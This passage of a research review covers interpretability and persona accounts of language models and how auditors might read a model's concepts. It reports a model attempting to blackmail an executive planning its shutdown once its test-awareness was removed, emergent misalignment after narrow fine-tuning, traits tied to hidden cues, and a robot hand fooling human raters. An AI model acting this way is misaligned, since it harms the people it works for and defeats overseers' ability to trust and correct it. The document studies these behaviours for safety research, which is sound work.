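Their method, the Jacobian lens, assigns a direction in the model's activations to every token in its vocabulary. The direction for "spider" is the one along which a small increase makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" at that point or later. To find these directions at a given layer, the researchers calculated

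*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

where *h* is the activations at that layer and *h*_final the activations at the last layer, at the same or a later position in the text. The average covers 1,000 texts. Multiplying a new set of activations by *J*, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a ranked list of words. Leaving out *J* gives the logit lens, which was less reliable in earlier layers.

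About 25 of these directions were typically active at once in the middle layers. The combinations these directions can form, which the researchers call the J-space, accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in activations at any layer.

The researchers then intervened on the J-space. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a broader test, where a single swap, such as China for France, had to change the answers to several different questions, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength.

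To test whether the J-space matters more than the rest, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over texts about each concept. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then swapped one part at a time. In one experiment, the model had to name something it had been told to think of, such as a sport. In the other, it had to answer a question that required an unstated intermediate step.

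| | Inside the J-space | Outside the J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Naming: share of the representation's variation | 6–7% | About 93% |
| Naming: swaps that put the new item in the model's top five answers | 59% | 5% |
| Reasoning: share of the representation's variation | 10–15% | 85–90% |
| Reasoning: swaps that produced the expected new answer | 61% | 28% |

Even the 28% mostly depended on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space activity at its original values, swapping the outside part produced the new answer only 6% of the time.

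The effect on naming is partly built into the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on later words. The effect on reasoning is more surprising, because the model never writes the intermediate concept. This second effect is strong evidence that the share of variation a part accounts for is a poor measure of its influence. In the "refuse" example, the untested part might have contributed almost nothing or nearly everything.

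Much of the model's processing still happens outside the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in its language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when a French sentence interrupted it. In another test, the model broke lines at the right width although no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each position across many layers, accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

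Gurnee and colleagues describe the unaffected tasks as automatic, and report that sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space mostly track grammar and bookkeeping. They do not claim that this is true of everything outside the J-space, and they warn that sufficiently practiced misbehavior might become automatic and bypass it. An auditor who looked for plans and motives only in the readable J-space might therefore miss some.

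In one audit, the lens did help explain a model's good behavior. When Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. So the model held back partly because it recognized that it was being tested.

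The lens has its own selection problem because it can only produce words from the model's vocabulary. A concept that takes several words, such as "prompt injection", appears in pieces, and one with no name may not appear recognizably at all. Some of the word lists made no sense to the researchers, and they have not systematically measured how often this happens. Most lists from roughly the first third of the layers were unreadable. The experiments show that some influential representations have names, but not what share do.

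In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a language model from the start to make its predictions partly through labeled concepts, rather than inferring legibility from behavior. They report that its representations matched human concepts more closely as they scaled it up, but they tested their own model with their own measures.

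## Judging whether training on human text gives a model human concepts

The Jacobian lens matched some of Claude's intermediate concepts to words, such as "spider" in the question about legs. Such words might fit because people wrote the text that the model learned from, so the model may have learned their concepts too. This argument, the shortcut described at the start, depends on what a network must learn to predict human text and on whether later training keeps what it learned.

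### What predicting a story requires

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token in books, web pages and other documents. In post-training, developers adjust it so that it responds to users as a helpful assistant would.

Marks and colleagues illustrate the first stage with a story that the pre-trained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, but doesn't know he has been pursuing the same job for months. He gives her a lukewarm reference. Tracking what David wants and what Linda doesn't know helps predict how such a story continues. Training rewards better predictions, so it favors networks that distinguish wanting from having and believing from knowing. Similar distinctions about the writer help predict a speech or a forum argument.

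In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested whether models rely on word patterns, such as a link between "devastated" and sadness, by using 96 short scenes that each convey one of eight emotions without naming it. A scene about grief describes a table set for two, with an untouched plate beside a photograph and an urn. Keeman trained probes on the activations of six models, three of which had only been pre-trained. In all six, the probes perfectly separated the emotional scenes from 96 neutral ones. Probes for the particular emotion did worse on these scenes than on text with emotion words, by 4.6 to 6.7% in models with about 1 billion parameters but only 1.1 to 1.9% in models with 8 or 9 billion.

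The result for the pre-trained models supports the view that a network learns these distinctions by predicting text. It is weaker evidence that the network uses them. When Keeman copied activations from one passage into another, they carried over a general signal of emotion, but not which emotion it was. Keeman also wrote all the scenes, so the probes might have responded to a writing style. This is less likely given that neutral stories with similar detail and sentence structure scored 0.04 on the probe, compared with 0.999 for emotional ones.

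### The persona selection model

According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They distinguish the Assistant from the network that produces its words, much as a reader distinguishes a fictional character from its author. They think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, even if it doesn't make sense to attribute them to the network.

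The account also predicts that training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give the example's response to its input. This could explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow task causes harmful behavior elsewhere. In the best-known case, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world.

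Bayes's rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a network gives a 99% probability to a helpful Assistant and 1% to a malicious one. A helpful character would slip a security flaw into someone's code one time in 1,000, and a malicious one would do so half the time. After one example of such code, the probability of malice is

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

Suppose the user had instead asked for insecure code, perhaps for a security class. Both characters would write it, say, 90% of the time, so the probability of malice would stay at 1%. Real training adjusts a network much more gradually, but experiments have found the same contrast. Models trained on the same code with a prompt that requests it do not become broadly misaligned.

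This account is the basis for the expectation, described at the start, that audits will remain workable. They would work because dangerous traits would be familiar, represented as they are in human characters, and active while the network simulates the persona. Researchers can test this by looking for representations of character inside a model and changing the ones they find.

### Changing a model's character from inside

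In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. When they asked the copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. They then took 1,000 features whose activation had increased and steered the model with each one. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction *v* to the activations *h*:

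*h* → *h* + *sv*

A positive *s* strengthens the feature and a negative *s* weakens it. The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by assigning it a persona. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

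The feature also gave an early warning, since its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model still scored 0% on the test of misaligned behavior. However, Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy audit, because they already knew about the misbehavior, could produce it at will, and had fine-tuned the model only briefly. The feature also did not control every kind of misbehavior. Strengthening it led to more illegal recommendations but not more false statements, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce false statements.

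*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models with public parameters. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and brought misaligned ones back to near their original rates. The researchers also searched a million web documents for related material and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the features came from human writing, but showing that these stories created the features would require training a model without the stories.

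Another method starts from a trait that the researcher names. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a program that takes a trait such as "evil" or "sycophancy" (insincere flattery), generates prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite, and calculates

persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Any two sets of responses will have some difference between their averages, so obtaining a vector is weak evidence by itself. Steering two small open models with the vectors changed their behavior as expected, which is stronger evidence. The models talked about unethical acts when steered with the "evil" vector and flattered the user when steered with the "sycophancy" vector. The "evil" vector also tended to become active just before an evil response.

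When researchers steered fine-tuned models away from a bad trait, the trait weakened, but the models also became less capable. Adding the trait's vector during fine-tuning worked better. The bad examples would normally push the model's parameters toward the trait, but the vector already supplied that push, so training changed the parameters less. When the researchers removed the vector, the model mostly kept its good behavior, with little or no loss of capability.

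In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations that tracks how much a model is acting as the Assistant, its default character. According to Marks and colleagues, the Assistant lies at one end, near helpful human professionals, and steering toward the other end seems to make a model "forget" that it is an AI. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the Assistant end. The same direction existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent human characters with qualities similar to the Assistant's.

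In all these studies, intervening on the representation changed behavior, which makes them stronger evidence than a probe or a similarity score, since those can detect information that a model never uses. It is less clear how much of a model such representations cover. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on GPT-4o's pre-training data, so it was better suited to finding features from pre-training than features created by fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues raise a related form of the selection problem, that reused representations may be easier to interpret than new ones. They cite a study in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. But these features often concern refusals or questions about the model's emotions, so even a small share could matter a great deal to an auditor.

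The Assistant also differs from an ordinary character in a story. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the features active in Google's Gemma-3-4B when it answered as itself, played an assigned role such as a janitor or a dog, or wrote a story. Of the features they kept for comparison, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 with the assigned roles at three successive layers, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. A feature for validating the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of responses from the Assistant and every assigned role, but almost never in stories.

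This suggests that a chatbot playing a janitor is still partly the Assistant, while a janitor in one of its stories is not. But the numbers understate what the Assistant and story characters have in common, because before comparing the settings, Danilov and colleagues discarded features that were about equally active in all of them. They would have discarded a feature for anger or dishonesty that the network used for every kind of speaker.

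### What else might drive the model

Even if the Assistant's traits are readable, something else in the network might influence what it does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this, from the shoggoth, named after a tentacled monster in horror fiction, to the operating system.

| View | What lies behind the Assistant | What an audit of the Assistant alone could miss |
|---|---|---|
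| Shoggoth | An alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes | The goals that ultimately control the model |
| Router | A simple mechanism that selects which persona responds | Goals served by the choice of persona |
| Operating system | A simulator with no goals of its own | Faults in the simulation |

An example from Marks and colleagues shows why even a simple router would be a problem. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who would be telling the truth, whenever the Olympics come up. The system would deceive the user either way, but a probe for lying might detect only the lying Alice.

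Other views fall in between, such as one in which a second human-like persona plays the Assistant, as an actor would. Outside Anthropic, Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider the related question of which entity would have any beliefs or desires found in a language model. Their strongest candidates include the model as it runs in one conversation and two persona-based options. Anyone who reports that "the model wants" something should therefore say whether they mean one persona in one conversation or something that persists across all conversations.

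In an experiment that bears on these views, Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and request one of two tasks. If it lands heads, the user will ask for the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred tasks, and if it lands tails, for a program to poison a city's water supply, one of its least preferred. The message stops just before the result. When the model continued the user's text, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

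They ran 50 versions of this, pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five unpreferred ones, then swapping heads and tails. The model consistently favored the outcome that led to the preferred task. The pre-trained network it was built from typically gave each outcome about a 50% chance.

The result counts against the strictest form of the operating system view, in which the network is still a pure predictor of text after post-training. The outcome of a coin flip doesn't depend on which task Claude prefers, and the Assistant was not speaking. But the result doesn't show where the preference comes from. The network might have goals of its own that match the Assistant's, as in the shoggoth view. The Assistant's traits might affect everything the network writes, which a looser operating system view would allow. Or the network might have learned to predict stories in which events turn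 out as the Assistant would prefer.

The published example pairs a harmless task with a horrific one, so a general tendency to avoid harmful text could explain the result. Pairing two harmless tasks that Claude likes to different degrees would test that explanation. Researchers could also steer the model away from the Assistant end of the axis and repeat the coin flip. If the preference disappeared, that would favor leakage from the persona, while a preference that survived every change of persona would look more like the network's own.

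### Whether the account can be wrong

Chatbots make mistakes that people rarely make. Some have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or miscounted the R's in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then said it was correct and apologized for the confusion. Such behavior seems to be evidence against the view that the Assistant is a human-like character.

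Marks and colleagues reply with an example about a story character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know any better, or may be using the number to send readers a coded message. Only in the last case is the line not an attempt to portray the character. Marks and colleagues think chatbot errors usually resemble the author's ignorance, because the errors come from failed attempts to simulate a competent Assistant.

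This reply risks making the account impossible to refute, since no behavior could count against it if human-like behavior supports it and strange behavior is a failed simulation. The reply also seems strained as an explanation of why models compared 9.11 and 9.9 incorrectly, because the models that made this mistake could do much harder mathematics.

The reply can still be tested if its defenders predict where the failures should occur. If the network can't count the R's in "strawberry", it should also fail when it writes the lines of a spelling teacher in a story. If the teacher got the count right and the Assistant didn't, the network's ignorance would be a poor explanation for the error. Researchers could also look for the correct count in the network's internal representations when the Assistant answers wrongly. Finding it, with no sign that the Assistant was joking or lying, would suggest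 that something other than the character had determined the answer.

The account is easiest to prove wrong when it predicts an internal representation or the effect of new training. Post-training could have built the Assistant from scratch, with no connection to earlier characters, but the steering experiments suggest that it didn't. Those experiments concern character traits, however, and the account doesn't predict how a network carries out a task. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 matched the method a schoolchild would use, but its network used a different one. A person might therefore be able to interpret a model's motives but not the methods it uses to do arithmetic or plan a cyberattack.

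### Habits that spread from stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports results that fit this account less easily. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people who give advice. In 100 of them, someone insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers then had another model play a user seeking advice on everyday problems. The fine-tuned Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where this user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, it gave harmful advice to rude users in 0.9% of conversations.

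Even a preference that no character voiced could carry over to the model. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, was trained on stories in which characters willingly helped with spreadsheets, but the narration hinted through body language that they liked or disliked the work. When the model then had to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, it chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time if the characters had seemed to like the work, 43% if the narration had been neutral, and 16% if they had seemed to dislike it.

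The researchers also tested which characters the Assistant takes after. In one set of stories, half featured helpful characters who started talking about bees when told not to do something, and half featured dismissive characters who talked about crows in the same situation. Half of the datasets swapped the animals, in case one habit was easier to learn. After training, the Assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed.

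These results support part of the case for human concepts. To transfer habits this way, the network must treat the Assistant as similar to helpful human characters, even though the Assistant still identified itself as an AI. The similarity can extend to qualities few people would think to check. In another experiment, the Assistant adopted a habit 49.6% of the time from characters who owned things like an MIT mug, compared with 21.7% of the time from otherwise identical characters with ties to less prestigious universities.

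But no familiar type of person talks about bees when told not to do something, and the stories gave no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like. *Story Imprinting* therefore proposes a simpler mechanism, in which training links an internal state, such as "a helpful speaker has just been told not to do something", to the behavior that follows it in the stories. When a chat with the Assistant produces a similar state, the same behavior follows.

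Defenders of the persona account could say that post-training refines characters as well as selecting them, and that a refined character can have odd habits. This is reasonable, but it weakens the expectation that dangerous behavior will come from recognizable traits. An adviser that turns to sabotage after an insult might seem resentful, and a probe for resentment might detect the change. If training had instead linked sabotage to the mention of a bee, the harmful advice might still be recognizable, but an auditor would have no reason, based on human character, to look for that trigger.

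The evidence is limited because the researchers inferred similar internal states from behavior without examining activations. Other mechanisms could have produced the behavior. The researchers also wrote the stories to test these effects. In a pre-trained model, the transfer was much weaker when they mixed the stories with text like that used in pre-training.

### Traits hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, a model can pick up a trait from training data that contain nothing a person would connect with that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, fine-tune a related "student" model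 on the rest, and ask the student for its favorite animal. The student sometimes becomes more likely to say "cat".

This undermines the idea that people can predict a model's traits by reading its training data. But the trait is still familiar. The student had learned about cats and favorite animals from human text, and the numbers seem to have shifted its preference among things it already represented. An auditor who examined its activations might therefore find a preference that was invisible in the data.

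Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile and depends on a common shortcut in fine-tuning called LoRA. Instead of changing a whole table of weights *W*, LoRA leaves it fixed and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

new weights = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

The rank *r* limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets its size. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The researchers varied the rank for a teacher that had a preference for wolves. The student was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it with its usual opening instruction, which identifies it as Qwen, and tested it with and without that instruction. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

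| Rank | Wolves mentioned, with the instruction | Wolves mentioned, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the model's weights in the ordinary way. This makes subliminal learning less of a general threat than it first appeared, at least for open models. Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation applies.

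The researchers also traced the source of the student's preference. In tests with cats and eagles, most of the effect returned when they applied the LoRA changes only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its instruction. When they applied the changes everywhere else, the effect largely disappeared. Training had tied a familiar preference to an arbitrary cue, so an auditor who tested the model without its usual instruction could easily miss the preference.

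## Judging whether readable concepts last as models surpass people

A model can learn from human text only the concepts that people have written about. A model that predicts or plans better than any person may need other concepts, and auditors who could at first read its internal representations might gradually lose that ability. Whether this happens depends partly on where human concepts come from. A stronger model should keep them, and perhaps add to them, if they mostly reflect the structure of the world, but it might replace them if they mostly reflect the limits and purposes of human minds.

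### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A mouse fleeing from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not the position of each hair. Chan, Lang and Jenner use this example in *Natural Abstractions* (2023) to explain why different learners might arrive at the same concepts. Most details of a system get lost in noise before they can affect anything far away, so most learners need to predict the same few things about it.

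The idea comes from John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides it into three claims:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary captures everything that matters far away.
2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of learners find and use roughly the same summaries.

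For example, when balls bounce around in a box, chaos soon makes it impossible to tell where each one started. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box don't change, so anyone predicting how the box affects its surroundings would use those three numbers.

In an early follow-up, Wentworth simulated randomly connected networks of variables and compared distant regions of 110 variables each. About three to ten numbers, depending on how one counts, were enough to summarize the information one region carried about another. This supported the first claim but could not test the second, because people have no concepts for parts of a random network.

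Chan and colleagues distinguish further versions of the convergence claim. Learners might all draw on a common stock of summaries, with each using only some of them. The stock might also be discrete, with gaps between concepts. Without gaps, one learner could track a gear's speed and another a blend of its speed and temperature, with endless blends in between. These versions differ in how much they would help someone trying to interpret a model.

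| Claim | Would it make a model legible? |
|---|---|
| The world allows short summaries | No, because a model and people could use different ones |
| Learners draw on a common stock | Partly, because a model could use some that people do not |
| The stock is discrete | It would help, because a model's concept would rarely be a near miss for one of ours |
| Everyday human concepts are in the stock | Together with the other claims, it would make shared concepts likely |

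Even all four together would not be enough, because people would still have to find the shared concepts in the model's activations, and those concepts would have to affect what the model does.

The evidence that different minds share a common stock of concepts is mixed. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already favor certain ways of dividing up the world. But human babies have similar brains, so this may not extend to AI models. Chan and colleagues cite image networks that developed similar internal circuits, but also networks that learned different representations of the same algebra problem, even with the same design and data in the same order. The similarity measurements described earlier mostly support agreement on broad categories.

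### When one learner's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell proved a theorem about when a concept is sure to carry over. Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as two separate regions of a gas. Each has an internal variable that accounts for every connection between the regions. Alice wants to be certain that someone could work out her variable, *A*, from Bob's variable, *B*, whatever Bob uses. This is guaranteed exactly when *A* meets two conditions:

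P(*X*₁, *X*₂ given *A*) = P(*X*₁ given *A*) × P(*X*₂ given *A*)

H(*A* given *X*₁) = 0 and H(*A* given *X*₂) = 0

The first condition means that once Alice knows *A*, she learns nothing more about one region by looking at the other. The second, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, means that she can determine *A* from either region alone. Temperature roughly meets both conditions. Alice can determine it from a sample of either region, and once she knows it, she learns almost nothing about the molecules in one region from those in the other.

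The proof is that Bob's variable accounts for everything that connects the regions, so it must contain any information found in both, including temperature. The conditions are also necessary, because Bob could use the complete state of either region as his variable, and Alice's variable would then have to follow from that region alone.

The guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately:

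H(*A* given *B*) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

Here ε₁ measures how far *B* falls short of explaining the connection, and ε₂ is the most uncertainty that either part leaves about *A*. Suppose Bob knows how biased a coin is, while Alice records which side came up more often in 1,000 flips. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, seeing another 1,000 flips would leave an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her record. Bob's variable explains the connection perfectly, so ε₁ is zero and his variable leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's record. For comparison, a single fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty.

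The theorem is less reassuring about a model that surpasses people, because it works in only one direction. If Bob tracks every molecule in one region, Alice's temperature follows from his variable, but she can't work out the molecules from the temperature. People might likewise find temperature in such a model but be unable to read the rest.

The theorem also doesn't account for how hard the translation is. The product of two primes determines both of them, as 3,127 determines 53 and 59, but nobody knows a practical way to recover two large primes from a 600-digit product on today's computers. A familiar concept could likewise be present in a model's activations but very hard to extract.

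Finally, Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions about the two parts. A person and a far more capable model might do so for a box of gas, but not where the model predicts better than the person. The theorem therefore covers the concepts a stronger model would need for ordinary things, but not the ones that let it predict better than people.

### Why readability might peak

Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the persona selection model, has conjectured that readability rises and falls as models improve. Evan Hubinger describes this conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), but warns that the description is his own interpretation. In this account, very simple models are easy to read. Somewhat stronger ones are harder because they can't represent whole concepts and rely on confused ones. Models then become easier to read as their concepts approach ours, and harder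 again when they find better concepts that people don't have.

The readability tests on image networks can't confirm or refute this curve, because none of them compared weak networks with ones far better than people. The peak might also come at different times for different subjects, so a model could be past it in chess but still before it in plumbing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the view that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thinks models are already very unlike us. He has written that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and that its thoughts are not built from human concepts. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, considers what would follow if this were true. In an extreme case, a faithful translation of a concept such as "human" into the model's own concepts might be too long to fit in the model. No one could then reliably tell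 the model what to protect, and interpretability research would find only rough correlations that fail in new situations. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's position a probability of about 10 to 20%.

Yudkowsky, apparently replying to the post himself, makes a narrower claim. He expects some overlap between human and AI concepts that only predict nature, such as electrons, less between concepts about possible actions, and least between concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, whether a problem is "easy to understand" depends on who has to understand it. A model that experiences nothing like effort might instead sort problems by which of seven methods works on them. He includes human values and the willingness to accept correction in this last group. If he is right, an auditor might be able to interpret a model's concepts of physics but not its goals.

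Another reader of the post objected that a model whose concepts did not translate into ours could not learn from our books and would have to rediscover physics. Language models do learn from books, so they must have some translation between their concepts and ours. But a model might use human concepts only to read and write, and plan with different ones.

Leo Gao (2023), in *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, describes a superhuman system in which most circuits predict events in the world and a separate set uses more human-like concepts to predict people. Gao expects the concepts in the first group to diverge further from ours as the system becomes more capable. He remains somewhat hopeful because some concepts may be universal enough to survive, or to be easily derived from whatever replaces them.

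Wentworth argues instead that unfamiliar concepts may still be learnable. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they would quickly recognize it as a distinct thing if they moved somewhere snowy. He expects most new machine concepts to be like this, at least until models become so large that some of their concepts cannot fit in a human brain. Readability would then fall only until people learned the new concepts. That could take a long time, since physicists needed decades to develop quantum mechanics and most people never learn it.

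### Predicting people without thinking like them

Learning to predict human text may not stop language models from drifting away from human concepts. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting a writer can require abilities the writer never had. Suppose a web page lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to multiply 53 by 59, but a model that reads from left to right sees 3,127 first and has to factor it. Yudkowsky doesn't expect models to manage this for large primes, but he argues that training keeps rewarding better predictions even after a model has passed the skill of the people it predicts.

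Predicting text is also an odd task for a person. To predict what a class of children would write as the answer to 7 × 8, a model might need to give 56 a probability of 90% and 54 a probability of 4%, although no child has those probabilities in mind. Gao adds that some models receive the word "tree" as one of four unrelated tokens, depending on whether it has a capital letter and whether a space comes before it, while its different meanings share the same tokens.

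A model still needs some human concepts to predict people, as with the story of Linda and David, but it may use them only as knowledge about people. A historian of astrology can predict what an astrologer would write about Mars but make plans without consulting a horoscope. Finding the concept of a horoscope in the historian's mind would therefore reveal little about how the historian makes decisions.

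Gao makes a similar distinction with trees. People have some procedure for deciding whether a thing is a tree, and a good plastic tree can fool it. A model that predicts what people write must represent the result of that procedure. Whether the thing really is a tree, which people could judge better if they learned more biology, is less useful for the prediction. A researcher who finds a "tree" direction may therefore have found a direction for "people would call this a tree". Confusing the two is harmless for trees but harmful for concepts like "safe" or "honest".

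### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu turned this problem into a thought experiment in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The owners also want to know whether the diamond will really be there, so they train a readout that answers this question from the predictor's activations. People watch the videos and provide the training answers.

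At least two kinds of readout could learn to give these answers. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of where the diamond is and reports it. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

| What happens | What people answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | It is there | It is there | It is there |
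| A thief takes it, leaving an empty stand | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

The direct translator and the human simulator score equally on examples that people judge correctly, but where people are fooled, training favors the human simulator, which is the wrong readout. Suppose the owners collect 10,000 labeled examples, and a trick has fooled the labelers in 20 of them. The direct translator matches 99.8% of the labels, and the human simulator matches all of them.

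Removing every doubtful example would at best leave the two readouts tied, and the outcome would then depend on which is easier to learn. If the predictor represents the diamond much as people do, the direct translator could be very simple. If it represents only the paths of particles, translating them into "the diamond is gone" could be harder than simulating a person. The natural abstraction hypothesis therefore bears on which readout would be easier to learn in the vault example. Christiano and his co-authors considered many ways to make training favor the direct translator and described a case in which each might fail.

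Gao discusses an argument by Collin Burns, another AI researcher, that the true answer should be simpler to specify than someone's opinion of it. Burns argues that a fairly short list of correct answers to questions beyond human knowledge, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, would be enough to single out a readout that reports the truth. Gao replies that a short description can hide an enormous amount of work. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a sentence, but mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1859.

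A real system has exploited human judgment in a similar way. In an experiment Gao mentions, people rewarded a simulated robot hand when it appeared to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping on video.

A probe has the same weakness if people supplied its labels. Researchers could test for it by giving the labelers less information than the researchers have. They might show the labelers one camera, train the readout on their answers, and then try thefts that only a second camera reveals. If the readout still indicates that the object is there, it is probably simulating the labelers. A readout that detects the thefts passes, but it might be simulating a person who can see both cameras. The test can't cover tricks that no person could detect, and a model that surpasses people may find some.

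### Teaching people a machine's concepts

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn concepts from a stronger player. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. Researchers still found familiar chess concepts in its activations. Imitation can't explain that match, so the match is good evidence that AlphaZero and people share concepts, at least in a game whose rules are the same for both.

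Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with others that it had considered and rejected. For each concept, they searched for a direction *v*, using as few units as possible, such that

*v* · *z*(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

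where *z* is AlphaZero's activations for positions along each line and the dot means adding up unit-by-unit products. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

They then recruited four leading grandmasters. Each tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in such positions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four scored higher in the last round than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

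This supports Wentworth's expectation that people can learn unfamiliar concepts. But each player had only about a dozen positions per round, so the smallest gain was about one extra solution. Practice might also have helped, and there was no comparison group that studied unrelated positions to test this. The researchers had already discarded concepts that the weaker network could not learn, so the results are weak evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The students were also among the best players in the world, and an auditor facing a model's concepts in biology or software might need comparable expertise in those fields.

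The grandmasters learned from examples, but a language model may be able to describe a concept in words. *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), by John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, argues that people will need new words for what models learn. Their method, neologism learning, has three steps, which *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* summarizes:

1. Researchers add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training examples ask for "a ~concept answer" and show the kind of answer they want.
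2. They ask the model what the new word means.
3. They put the model's explanation into a prompt in place of the word, and check whether it produces the same kind of answer.

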